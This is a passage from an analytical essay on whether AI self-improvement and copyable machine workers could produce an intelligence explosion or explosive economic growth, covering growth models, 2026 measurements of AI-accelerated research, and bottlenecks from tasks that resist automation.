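If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation again, with r = 1 + *l* − *b*. Growth is singular if *l* is larger than *b*, which means the extra labour from each improvement more than makes up for new ideas being harder to find. With *l* = 0.5, growth is singular if *b* is 0.3 (r = 1.2) but not if *b* is 0.7 (r = 0.8).

The derivation assumes that AI does all the research. As long as people have to do an essential part of it, labour doesn't double when A does, so progress is slower. A growing supply of chips would speed it up.

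The literature uses the letter r for two numbers that are easy to confuse. One is the exponent in the growth equation. The other, used by Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and others who write for the research organisation Forethought, is the ratio *l*/*b*, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when research input doubles. Both pass 1 at the same point, when *l* equals *b*, but they generally differ otherwise. If *l* is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.2, then *b* is about 0.42 and the exponent is only 1.08. With k = 0.5, the equation then reaches infinity in year 24. Mistakenly using 1.2 as the exponent gives year 10.

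The derivation also leaves out machines getting smarter. A measures how cheaply AI does research at a human level, so when A rises, the same money buys more researchers. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", and warns that an important gap remains because nobody using this approach has modelled an *intelligence* explosion. He treats such models as something like a lower bound, because AI systems would presumably do research to make themselves more intelligent as well as cheaper. This matters a lot for the argument between Hanson and Good, because the best-developed models of an intelligence explosion actually describe copyable workers whose owner has put them to work on AI research.

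### Each round takes time

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if a system became slightly better at research every second and used the gain at once. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next. Ord calls the time each round of this takes the "generation time".

Suppose each generation takes exactly a year, and each system increases A by the growth equation's yearly rate at that system's own level. The next A is then A + 0.5 × A^1.2. Over the first five years, A rises to 1.5, 2.3, 3.7, 6.1 and 10.4. At year ten, when A became infinite in the continuous version, it is about 370.

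That figure is not directly comparable with the 148 in the table, because yearly rounds slow growth in every case. With yearly rounds, A reaches 58 at year ten if r = 1 and 23 if r = 0.8. A still grows fastest with r = 1.2, and its growth is super-exponential: it rises by 50% in the first year, by 137% in the tenth and about fivefold in the fifteenth. But A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Ord shows that this holds however steeply improvement depends on A, provided that generation times don't shrink towards zero.

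This limit doesn't apply to the chip designers whose rounds take two years, then one, then six months. Ord credits the example to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Growth in the example is singular because the rounds get shorter, and it would be singular even if each round added only a fixed amount to A.

Shrinking rounds don't always produce a singularity. If the rounds take 2 years, then 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 and so on, they become as short as you like, but their total length grows without limit. The designers finish ten rounds in just under six years, a hundred in about ten and a thousand in fifteen, but there is no date by which they have finished infinitely many. By Ord's theorem, growth is singular exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Both conditions must hold, so even a process that multiplies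 A by 2^A in every round has no singularity if the rounds shrink only as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

Even the continuous equations allow growth that is super-exponential but not singular. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log A, which might describe a population of AI researchers in which each one becomes slightly more productive as the population grows. Starting from 2, A reaches about 7 after one unit of time, 170 after two and more than a million after three, but it stays finite at every date. The economists' equation excludes this case because it only allows powers of A, and every power above 1 produces a singularity. Ord thinks super-exponential growth without a singularity becomes the normal case once rounds take time.

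### Ord's phases

If generation times can't go to zero, a singular model must fail before it reaches infinity. Ord expects that to happen fairly early. Some rounds of improvement can take only seconds, such as when an AI system rewrites the program that feeds it instructions, but those gains run out quickly if the AI model itself stays the same. Developing a better way to train a model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

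He describes a sequence that he finds plausible:

0. Human researchers drive progress, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
1. AI takes over more of the research and generation times fall, so the growth rate climbs. This phase is super-exponential.
2. Generation times reach their minimum. AI does all the research, and A grows exponentially again, much faster than before.
3. A approaches a ceiling and growth levels off.

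Solomonoff's example shows how the middle phases work if we assume that no round can take less than three months. The rounds last 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later round also lasts 3. After three years and nine months, the designers are 16 times as fast as at the start, and from then on their speed rises 16-fold every year. Their speed never becomes infinite, but it would be hard to call this growth a fizzle, because by year ten their speed has doubled 29 times, to more than 500 million times its starting level.

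Ord argues that singular growth is harder to get than recent models suggest, but that this doesn't make self-improvement safe or manageable. Even if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

The ceiling in phase 3 might be much lower than the physical limits of intelligence. Ord lists several possible ceilings, such as the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or a lack of training data in fields where little has been written down. An explosion could also stall because of faults in the system that started it. His list gives good reasons to doubt that an explosion would end in near-perfect reasoning, which discussions of superintelligence often assume.

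### The case for an explosion

In "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", Yudkowsky frames the dispute as one about returns on reinvested cognition, meaning how much thinking ability a mind gains by using what it has to improve itself. His best evidence comes from evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew roughly fourfold after the split from the chimpanzees' line. Natural selection did not have to become exponentially stronger for this to happen, and later increases in brain size don't seem to have added less ability than earlier ones. He also notes that the engineers who kept improving chips for decades had the same brains throughout. Their record therefore reflects what constant intelligence can do, and a team that got smarter with each round should do better.

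The evolutionary argument is about real intelligence, which the economists' models leave out, but it is hard to turn into a value of r. Natural selection doesn't search for improvements the way a research team does. And much of what sets people apart from chimpanzees is accumulated culture, so part of the apparent return on bigger brains might be a return on being able to learn from each other.

Eth and Davidson try to measure the returns instead. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they ask whether AI research on software alone, with a fixed stock of chips, could sustain itself. They look at how much past research effort has improved efficiency in fields such as computer vision, and conclude that the ratio *l*/*b* could well be above 1. In a follow-up, Davidson and Tom Houlden use a central value of 1.2 for this ratio, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.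 They give about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

That 20% is striking because even the people best known for taking a software explosion seriously think a very dramatic one is unlikely. Their range for the ratio also includes values at which growth would fade quickly.

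Another Forethought paper, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, adds two slower feedback loops, in which AI could design better chips and later build and run more chip factories. If software research stopped producing improvements, these loops might sustain progress. They have much longer generation times, so by Ord's reasoning they would be further from singular growth, though they would raise the limit on how far AI could improve.

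### Thorstad's case against

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the hypothesis makes a very strong claim, because it requires growth to keep accelerating until machines far exceed human intelligence. He thinks such a claim needs correspondingly strong evidence, and that its defenders, including Chalmers, have mostly offered reasons why growth might begin.

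He is doubtful mainly because ideas get harder to find. According to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues, doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

We can use the research equation to check how much this counts against an explosion. An 18-fold rise in researchers is a little over four doublings, and over the same four decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. For growth to have stayed steady, L^*l* must have risen as fast as A^*b*, so *l*/*b* was about 20 divided by 4, or 5, which is far above 1. Ideas did get harder to find, but much more slowly than chips improved. If the researchers had run on those chips, the gains would have easily outpaced the rising difficulty.

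The figure of 5 is probably too high, because the calculation attributes all the progress to researchers even though chip companies also increased their spending on factories and equipment. For productivity in the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply a ratio of only about a third. Returns therefore differ greatly between fields, and AI software could resemble either chips or the wider economy. In a 2024 survey of methods for estimating such returns, Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho found values both above and below 1, with the chess program Stockfish slightly below. Thorstad is right that the increasing difficulty of finding ideas could stop an explosion, but that difficulty alone doesn't show that it will.

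Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Chess programs, for instance, needed exponentially more computing power to gain rating points at a steady pace. Ord's paper offers a good reply, although he aims it at a general confusion in the literature rather than at Thorstad specifically. A chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning. Steady growth in rating points is therefore exponential growth in those odds, and no agreed fact settles which scale measures intelligence.

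The reply is weaker for weather forecasting, where gains in accuracy have also needed exponentially more computing power and people care about the error in degrees. If most of the useful results of intelligence improve in the same way, r could be well above 1 for efficiency while the world changed rather slowly.

Ord shows that if a measure goes to infinity, its logarithm does too, at the same date, so switching between them doesn't change whether or when this happens. But some measures can become infinite harmlessly. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, publishes their "time horizon", which is the length of task, based on how long people take to do it, that a system completes with a given success rate. This could become infinite just because a system had stopped making mistakes on one type of task, even if it was still bad at learning new skills or at anything the test leaves out.

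### What companies and evaluators measured in 2026

Until 2026, estimates of r for AI had to rely on older software. The first detailed measurements of AI speeding up AI research appeared in autumn 2026.

The most important estimate comes from METR, where a small team spent 11 weeks examining research inside Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks. It tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*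 (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

A doubled pace of AI progress implies that researchers are getting much more than twice as much done. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress also comes from bigger training runs, so algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour, and if the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the figure by autumn would have to be higher still, maybe ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve.

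The squaring comes from setting the exponent *l* to one half. Cotra's estimate is reassuring in one way, because it means that a tenfold rise in research labour only doubled the speed. But AI provided that tenfold rise very quickly, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration.

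OpenAI instead measured how often its agents finish a research task with no human help. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers its staff's use of agents, their experiments and their code. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents managed 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agents a day. OpenAI still described people as central to AI development.

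A success rate doesn't directly measure how much faster research would go. If research consisted entirely of two-to-four-hour tasks, and agents instantly did 46% of the work, measured in hours, while people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.85 times as fast. This estimate leaves out the time people spend checking agents' work and redoing what failed, as well as the new experiments that agents make possible, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

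In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) uses the same data to argue against the forecasters. He compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI with the length expected from benchmark trends, and finds the trends too optimistic by a factor of 33. For Google's internal data the factor is 41. This is a serious problem for anybody who forecasts from benchmarks, but less of one for METR's result, which concerns how much faster models are improving. However, METR also relied largely on tasks with clear answers.

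### Research taste

Besides writing code, researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them, an ability they call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) introduces a test designed to isolate it. On each of eight AI research tasks, the model being tested describes experiments in words, and a second AI system, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single chip and reports the results. The model may use up to 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, at least two per task, and their best attempt at each task set the standard for it.

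Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, matched the experts' scores with 2.3 times less computing, though the uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. This efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. Each run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The same runs look much less explosive if we ignore how much computing a model used and compare only its final result with the expert's. By that measure, scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. The models had mainly become quicker at reaching results that good researchers could also achieve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, as it often is in real research, efficiency fell by about half, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

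They also classified 540 of the models' submissions by novelty and found that every component already existed in the literature. This is weak evidence that the models can't invent anything new, because the human experts didn't either. About 40 hours on one chip may be too little for inventing something.

To work out what their result would mean for self-sustaining progress, Jaffe and Sherburn build on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), in which Tom Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on an index that combines many benchmarks. For algorithms to keep improving without outside help, each extra point on the index has to raise effective research effort by about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues estimated about 9% from the speed-ups that companies had reported, which put AI below the threshold, but their estimate left out taste. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if taste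 improves in real laboratories as it does on their test, progress becomes self-sustaining over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the value of better researchers.

This result depends on full automation. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take up more than about 30% of spending. The best available estimates therefore fall on both sides of the threshold, and small changes in the assumptions move them across it.

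### Forecasts from the same evidence

METR's assessment influenced the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

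Then in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's figures that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as before. Their own model, even with its most aggressive settings, had given this less than a 4% chance. They all now expect that in 2027 a company could replace all its human AI researchers and be better off, unless it deliberately slows down. They see a 35% to 65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

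They reached this in several ways, mostly by simple extrapolation. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the runs that match the 1.7, and a later date if the runs must also match a much smaller speed-up in May.

The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, since they rely on data from the same few months at one or two companies. The forecasters also say they couldn't work out why their model, which had given the present situation a one-in-twenty-five chance, was so wrong. The model needs repair, and fitting it to the new data doesn't show which part was at fault. The forecasts deserve attention mainly because of the measurement behind them.

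### Why none of this fixes r

To find r, we would need to know how the growth rate of A changes as A rises. In the growth equation, the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(r−1). So if the growth rate has doubled while A rose a hundredfold, r − 1 is log 2 divided by log 100, and r is 1.15. The hundredfold rise is invented, and with a tenfold rise the same doubling would give 1.30. METR's range of speed-ups adds to the uncertainty. For a hundredfold rise, a speed-up of 1.1 times gives an r of 1.02, and a speed-up of 2.9 times gives 1.23. If k is 0.5 at the moment of full automation, A would become infinite almost a century later with the lower r and less than nine years later with the higher one.

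Even with better data, r would be hard to estimate from progress in 2026, because AI research was still shifting from people to machines. This shift is the first of Ord's phases after the human-only one. Progress speeds up during it whatever r is, because machines are replacing slower workers. The derivation r = 1 + *l* − *b* applies only once machines have replaced nearly all the human researchers. A company's pace could double twice and then settle at a constant or falling growth rate because *b* turned out to be larger than *l*.

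Each measurement also covers only part of what r depends on. OpenAI's success rates measure how much of the labour AI can supply, TasteVal measures how well AI uses experiments, and METR's assessment measures the combined effect at one company. None of them measures how quickly ideas will get harder to find at levels of capability that nobody has reached. Ord points out more generally that whether growth is singular depends on the whole curve, so measurements over a limited stretch can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, which would be easier to measure than r.

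### Adding self-improvement to copied workers

The uncertainty about r matters less for Hanson's question than one might expect. In the economy described earlier, output is proportional to capital and growth starts at 4% a year. Growth reaches 30% once a machine worker costs about an eighth as much as at the start. If self-improvement lowers this cost in proportion to A, with k = 0.5 as before, and we ignore the length of each round, this takes about three years and four months when r is 1.2, four years when r is 1, and five years when r is 0.8. Without self-improvement, and with hardware prices halving every two years as Hanson assumed, it takes just under six years.

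In this example, an intelligence explosion brings the date forward by about two and a half years, and self-improvement that slowly fades brings it forward by about one. The upheaval comes in every case, because it depends on workers getting cheap enough, which many processes can achieve.

The difference after that date is much larger. By year ten, the economy grows 86% a year in the r = 0.8 case and 247% in the r = 1 case. With r = 1.2 and yearly rounds, it grows 460%. All of these figures leave out delays in putting new capital to use, which would lower the highest growth rates most.

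The calculation starts with machines that can already do nearly every job, a qualification that matters more for AI than for brain emulations. The AI systems of 2026 can't do that, and AI might well gain that ability through self-improvement. This wouldn't require an intelligence explosion, since r could stay below 1 throughout.

Self-improvement could also raise the limit on what machines can do. A million copies of a first-rate physicist could get through a century of physics in a short time, but they might never solve a problem that no human mind can grasp. Smarter machines might solve it, though machines that are merely cheaper to run would not necessarily do so. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make today's kind of AI good at tasks whose answers can't be scored automatically. An efficiency explosion could therefore make the economy grow at several hundred percent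 a year and leave the limit about the same. Only growth in intelligence itself would raise it, and the models don't yet describe such growth.

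## Checking for bottlenecks that would hold growth down

Most of the calculations so far are based on machines that can do nearly every job. If a few essential tasks still need people, or some steps take as long as they always did, these bottlenecks could make both copied workers and self-improving AI change the economy far less than the formulas suggest.

### How much the slowest tasks matter

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found that growth could explode if AI took over all production of goods and ideas, but that a few tasks resistant to automation might prevent it. Jones and Tonetti build on the 2019 model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) and call such tasks "weak links".

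How much a bottleneck matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If the elasticity is above 1, the economy can do without any single task. If it is below 1, the tasks complement one another and each is essential, just as a carmaker that has run out of wheels can't build more cars with extra engines.

With an elasticity of 0.5, output depends on the tasks the way a train's average speed depends on its speed over each stretch of track. If the train covers half the route instantly and the other half at its old speed, the journey takes half as long, so the average speed only doubles. Likewise, making half of all tasks free only doubles output. Making 90% free raises output tenfold, and making 99% free raises it a hundredfold.

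For any elasticity σ below 1, Jones and Tonetti's formula multiplies output by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where s is the share of all costs that used to go on the tasks that are now free. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1.

In this formula, people whose tasks are automated stay idle. In Erdil and Besiroglu's version, from their review of explosive growth, those workers move to the remaining tasks. If machines do 90% of tasks, the remaining 10% then get ten times as many workers, and output rises a hundredfold instead of tenfold.

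| Tasks made free | σ = 0.5, workers idle | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers idle | σ = 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 1.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 7 times | 720 times |

An accountant who loses their job can retrain as an electrician, but this takes years and they may not be good at the new work. A real economy would therefore probably end up between "idle" and "move", and closer to "move" if the change is slow.

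All the figures in the table assume unlimited free work on the automated tasks. If machines add only nine times as much work as people did before, output can't rise more than tenfold, even if machines can do every task. A tenfold rise meets the 30% threshold for explosive growth only if it happens within about nine years.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Erdil and Besiroglu use a range of 0.45 to 0.87, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Most estimates measure how easily firms as a whole replace workers with machines. Jones and Tonetti treat these as an upper limit for individual tasks, because some of that replacement comes from machines taking over new tasks.

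Computers also provide good evidence of bottlenecks. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. An elasticity of substitution below 1 would produce this fall, because spending would shift from what becomes abundant to what stays scarce.

An elasticity of 0.3 gives surprisingly small gains. Jones and Tonetti suppose that a third of US GDP goes to cognitive work, and that AI can do an unlimited amount of that work for free. GDP then rises by 18%. If the displaced workers could all do the remaining jobs equally well, the gain would be nearly 80%, still less than one doubling.

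But economists estimated these elasticities from gradual changes, and the estimates may be too low for a much bigger change that gives firms a reason to redesign their work. Redesign can remove a bottleneck without automating the task, as when push buttons made elevator operators unnecessary.

The same disagreement comes up over self-improvement. In a summary of Thorstad's case against the singularity, Riley Harris explains that AI progress depends on search, computation, storage and many smaller components, any of which could slow the whole. A commenter replied that researchers can often substitute one input for another. A laboratory that runs short of data can use more computing power to generate some, or look for algorithms that need less. This reply applies better to software, where researchers have many alternatives to try, than to chip factories, which are harder to find substitutes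 for.

### Gaps that AI leaves and a copied person would fill

An AI system can be superhuman at some mental tasks and poor at others, but an emulated person could in principle do every mental task the original could. To see how much this matters, suppose an economy has an elasticity of 0.5 and ten equally important tasks, seven mental and three physical, and that displaced workers stay idle.

If AI does four of the seven mental tasks in unlimited amounts, output rises by a factor of 1.7. If emulated people instead do ten times as much of all seven, it rises by a factor of 2.7, although none of them is smarter than the person they came from. Doing more of every task can therefore raise output more than doing unlimited amounts of some, which supports Hanson's view that no intelligence explosion is needed.

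The three physical tasks still limit what emulated people can achieve. Without robot bodies, they can't raise output more than 3.3 times in this example, no matter how many copies there are or how fast they think. If robot bodies let them do ten times as much of every task, output would rise tenfold.

Jones and Tonetti list some jobs that people seem likely to keep doing for decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. An emulation could probably negotiate the deal by video call. It would need a very capable robot body to care for the patient or rewire the building, and to run the kindergarten class it would also need the parents' consent. Professional sport might never accept emulations, since the audience pays to watch humans.

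The law could also reserve some work for humans even if machines could do it. An emulated doctor might know everything the original knows and still have no licence to practise. If governments required a human signature on every diagnosis, contract and court ruling, those signatures would be bottlenecks whether AI or brain emulations did the rest of the work.

Smarter machines might have an advantage over copied people here, because they could design good robots sooner. With an intelligence explosion, physical work could therefore stop being a bottleneck earlier. But more intelligence in tasks that machines already do cheaply adds little to growth until the other tasks speed up.

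### Experiments, chips and energy

Faster thinking doesn't speed up clinical trials or the growth of bacteria. If a drug takes ten years to develop and six of those go on clinical trials, researchers who think infinitely fast would still need six years. A person emulated at ten times human speed would experience a week-long cell culture as ten weeks of waiting. More copies of that person could run more experiments at once, which helps when researchers have many independent ideas to test, but not when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

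Gains therefore differ a great deal between fields. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* describes research scenarios by Alex Imas and colleagues in which AI takes on all nonphysical work. Scientific output doubles in some fields and rises 15-fold in computer science and statistics. The weak-link formula with an elasticity of 0.5 gives gains of these sizes if nonphysical work makes up half of costs in the fields where output doubles and 93% in computer science and statistics.

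The supply of chips limits the number of copyable workers. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that the world's computing hardware could run perhaps 100 million simulated workers at most, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force. The world has more chips now, but a rush to create workers would raise chip prices. Federal Reserve staff found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that data centre construction has already pushed up the price of memory chips. In the earlier Y = BK model, a hundredfold fall in the cost of a worker gave growth of 189% a year. If demand for chips then made those workers four times as expensive, growth would be 72% a year.

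Energy and land leave more room for growth. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, sunlight brings the Earth about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and cities and other built-up land cover about 1.5% of the habitable surface. They conclude that output could grow roughly a hundredfold even if nobody learned to use either more efficiently. At 30% a year, that would take less than 18 years. Land and energy could therefore end explosive growth early but wouldn't prevent it from starting.

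They also looked at how often a new obstacle had slowed growth as it accelerated from the farming era onward. A rough rule based on that record gave a 40% chance of another obstacle before growth becomes ten times as fast. They put the true chance much lower, partly because replacing human workers with machines could give a burst of growth even if some input later ran short. The 40% is based on only one past obstacle, the slowdown in population growth, so it is little more than a guess.

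### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to use those products. Laboratories can develop methods quickly, but adoption depends on how fast institutions change. Factories, for instance, gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal" technologies include electricity, which transformed the world, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

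Adoption figures so far fit this view fairly well. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that only about 13% of working-age adults used AI every day, and that generative AI was involved in 5.7% of working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024. A year later, Carollo and colleagues found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms still used AI very little or not at all.

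One reply is that a copyable worker, unlike an electric motor, could help with its own adoption. Emulated people would be especially well suited to this because they could read a badly written manual, ask a colleague what it means and pick up the unwritten rules of an office, so firms could put them into existing jobs without redesigning much. According to EconoTimes, Imas and colleagues think the economic effects of AI may depend on when it can do individual tasks well and when it can coordinate work within firms. An emulation of a good manager could do both from the first day.

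Erdil and Besiroglu also doubt that automation could take much longer than 30 to 40 years once AI starts to speed up growth noticeably. If full automation eventually raised output ten-thousandfold, average growth would be 12% a year over 80 years, 26% over 40 years and 36% over 30 years. So even on their estimate, a 40-year transition could keep average growth just under the threshold.

They think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because countries would gain so much by allowing AI. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England restricted the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery, but smugglers took both abroad anyway. The comparison is only partly convincing. Smuggling defeats a law meant to keep a technology inside one country, but a hospital can't easily hide that a machine is treating its patients. Rules about who may do a job could therefore last much longer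 than restrictions on owning a machine.

### Forecasts that include weak links

Jones and Tonetti simulated future economic growth under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. If machines keep improving as fast as they have in US private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing, growth starts at 4.2%, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people.

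So weak links delay the explosion in the faster simulation but don't prevent it. But if 3% of tasks can never be automated, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at those tasks.

The simulations depend on ChatGPT's estimates of how much work machines had taken over in the past. ChatGPT listed the essential tasks in each industry and estimated which ones machines did in each decade. By this count, machines did about a third of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, Jones and Tonetti's minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The general argument still holds in that case, but the dates deserve little confidence.

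Weak links also make growth a poor guide to how close an explosion is. Suppose machines take over another 1% of all tasks each year for a century, the elasticity is 0.5 and displaced workers stay idle. Output grows by 1% in the first year and 2% in the fifty-first. Growth passes 30% only in the ninety-seventh year, when the share of tasks left to people falls from 4% to 3%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue more generally that automating the last tasks is worth far more than automating the early ones, because each removes a larger part of what is holding output back.

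Another theoretical paper, *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), shows how an economy might get past its weak links. Production generates data, the data makes machines better at more tasks, and the extra output pays for more machines. In this model, data and machines together can produce runaway growth, though neither can alone. The result depends on data continuing to improve machines until they can replace people at every task, which someone who believes in permanent bottlenecks would dispute.

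According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, disagreement about weak links explains most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers. The range is very wide:

- Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree that AI capabilities are exploding, but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They think 4% to 5% is more reasonable.
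- Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and US growth reaches 15% a year. In their modest scenario AI adds less than half a percentage point.
- *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to a talk by Jones, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because its writer expects automation to happen sooner than Jones does.

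Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario would be an upheaval for workers even without explosive growth, with almost one in five cognitive workers unemployed.

Slow growth in output also wouldn't guarantee that people stay in control. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) warns that weak links might delay the benefits of AI and speed up its dangers. Strengthening a chain requires strengthening nearly every link, but breaking one link is enough to do damage. For example, someone with an AI superhuman only at programming might be able to hack the financial system long before AI could run a hospital.

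### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate, looked for early signs of a singularity in economic data. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists the six signs he proposed in a 2021 paper:

1. Capital easily replaces labour, with an elasticity above 1.
2. Productivity growth is rising.
3. Capital's share of income is rising.
4. The stock of capital is growing faster than output.
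5. Computers, software and other information capital are a growing share of all capital.
6. Productivity gains that the national accounts miss are growing.

Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was "not near". Only capital's share of income and the share of information capital moved in the direction a singularity would require, and both moved so slowly that it would have been about a century away.

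In his blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, Hanson accepted these results but pointed out that Nordhaus had tested only one of many possible models. In Nordhaus's simulation, capital gets 10% more productive every year and gradually replaces labour, with a constant elasticity of 1.25. Hanson challenged his readers to find a simple singularity model that fitted the data better.

Such tests would have difficulty detecting his own flooded plateau, where most jobs become open to machines at about the same price. Capital's share of income might then change little until shortly before machines reach that price. The tests are better at detecting a gradual transition.

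Economists at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab now update a similar set of tests every month. They kept three of Nordhaus's signs and added others, such as interest rates, because people have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon, and electricity generation, because machines need power. In July 2026, two of the 12 indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral. The Lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation". An earlier version of the tracker had rated interest rates as neutral, and they had since moved up to mild.

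The two strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are weaker evidence than they sound because both have only continued their earlier rise. The tracker compares recent data with forecasts that hold each trend flat from 2010, so a long, steady rise can count as strong evidence even if the trend has not changed recently. The indicators for growth in output, output per hour and overall productivity were all neutral.

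### Output and capability in 2026

AI's clearest effect on the US economy so far is a building boom. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, describe a sharp rise in investment in data centres and the chips and other equipment inside them. The companies that make AI models have also grown fast enough to account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

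The use of AI has changed much less. Carollo and colleagues found that its effects on overall productivity growth were still small, and they think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI. The effects on jobs were small and mixed.

Mathematics looked very different in the same year. According to Kahn, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written papers on open problems in October alone. Moll and Imas point to OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, as a sign that capabilities are already exploding.

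Machines have therefore become much more capable without an upheaval in economic output. This is evidence against the view that the economy would change as soon as machines could outdo the best human minds at something difficult. It is weaker evidence about what happens when machines can do most jobs, because under the weak-link formula, improving a small part of the economy raises output only slightly. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so with an elasticity of 0.5, making all of it free and unlimited would raise output by only about 2%. Pure mathematics accounts for a far smaller share of GDP.

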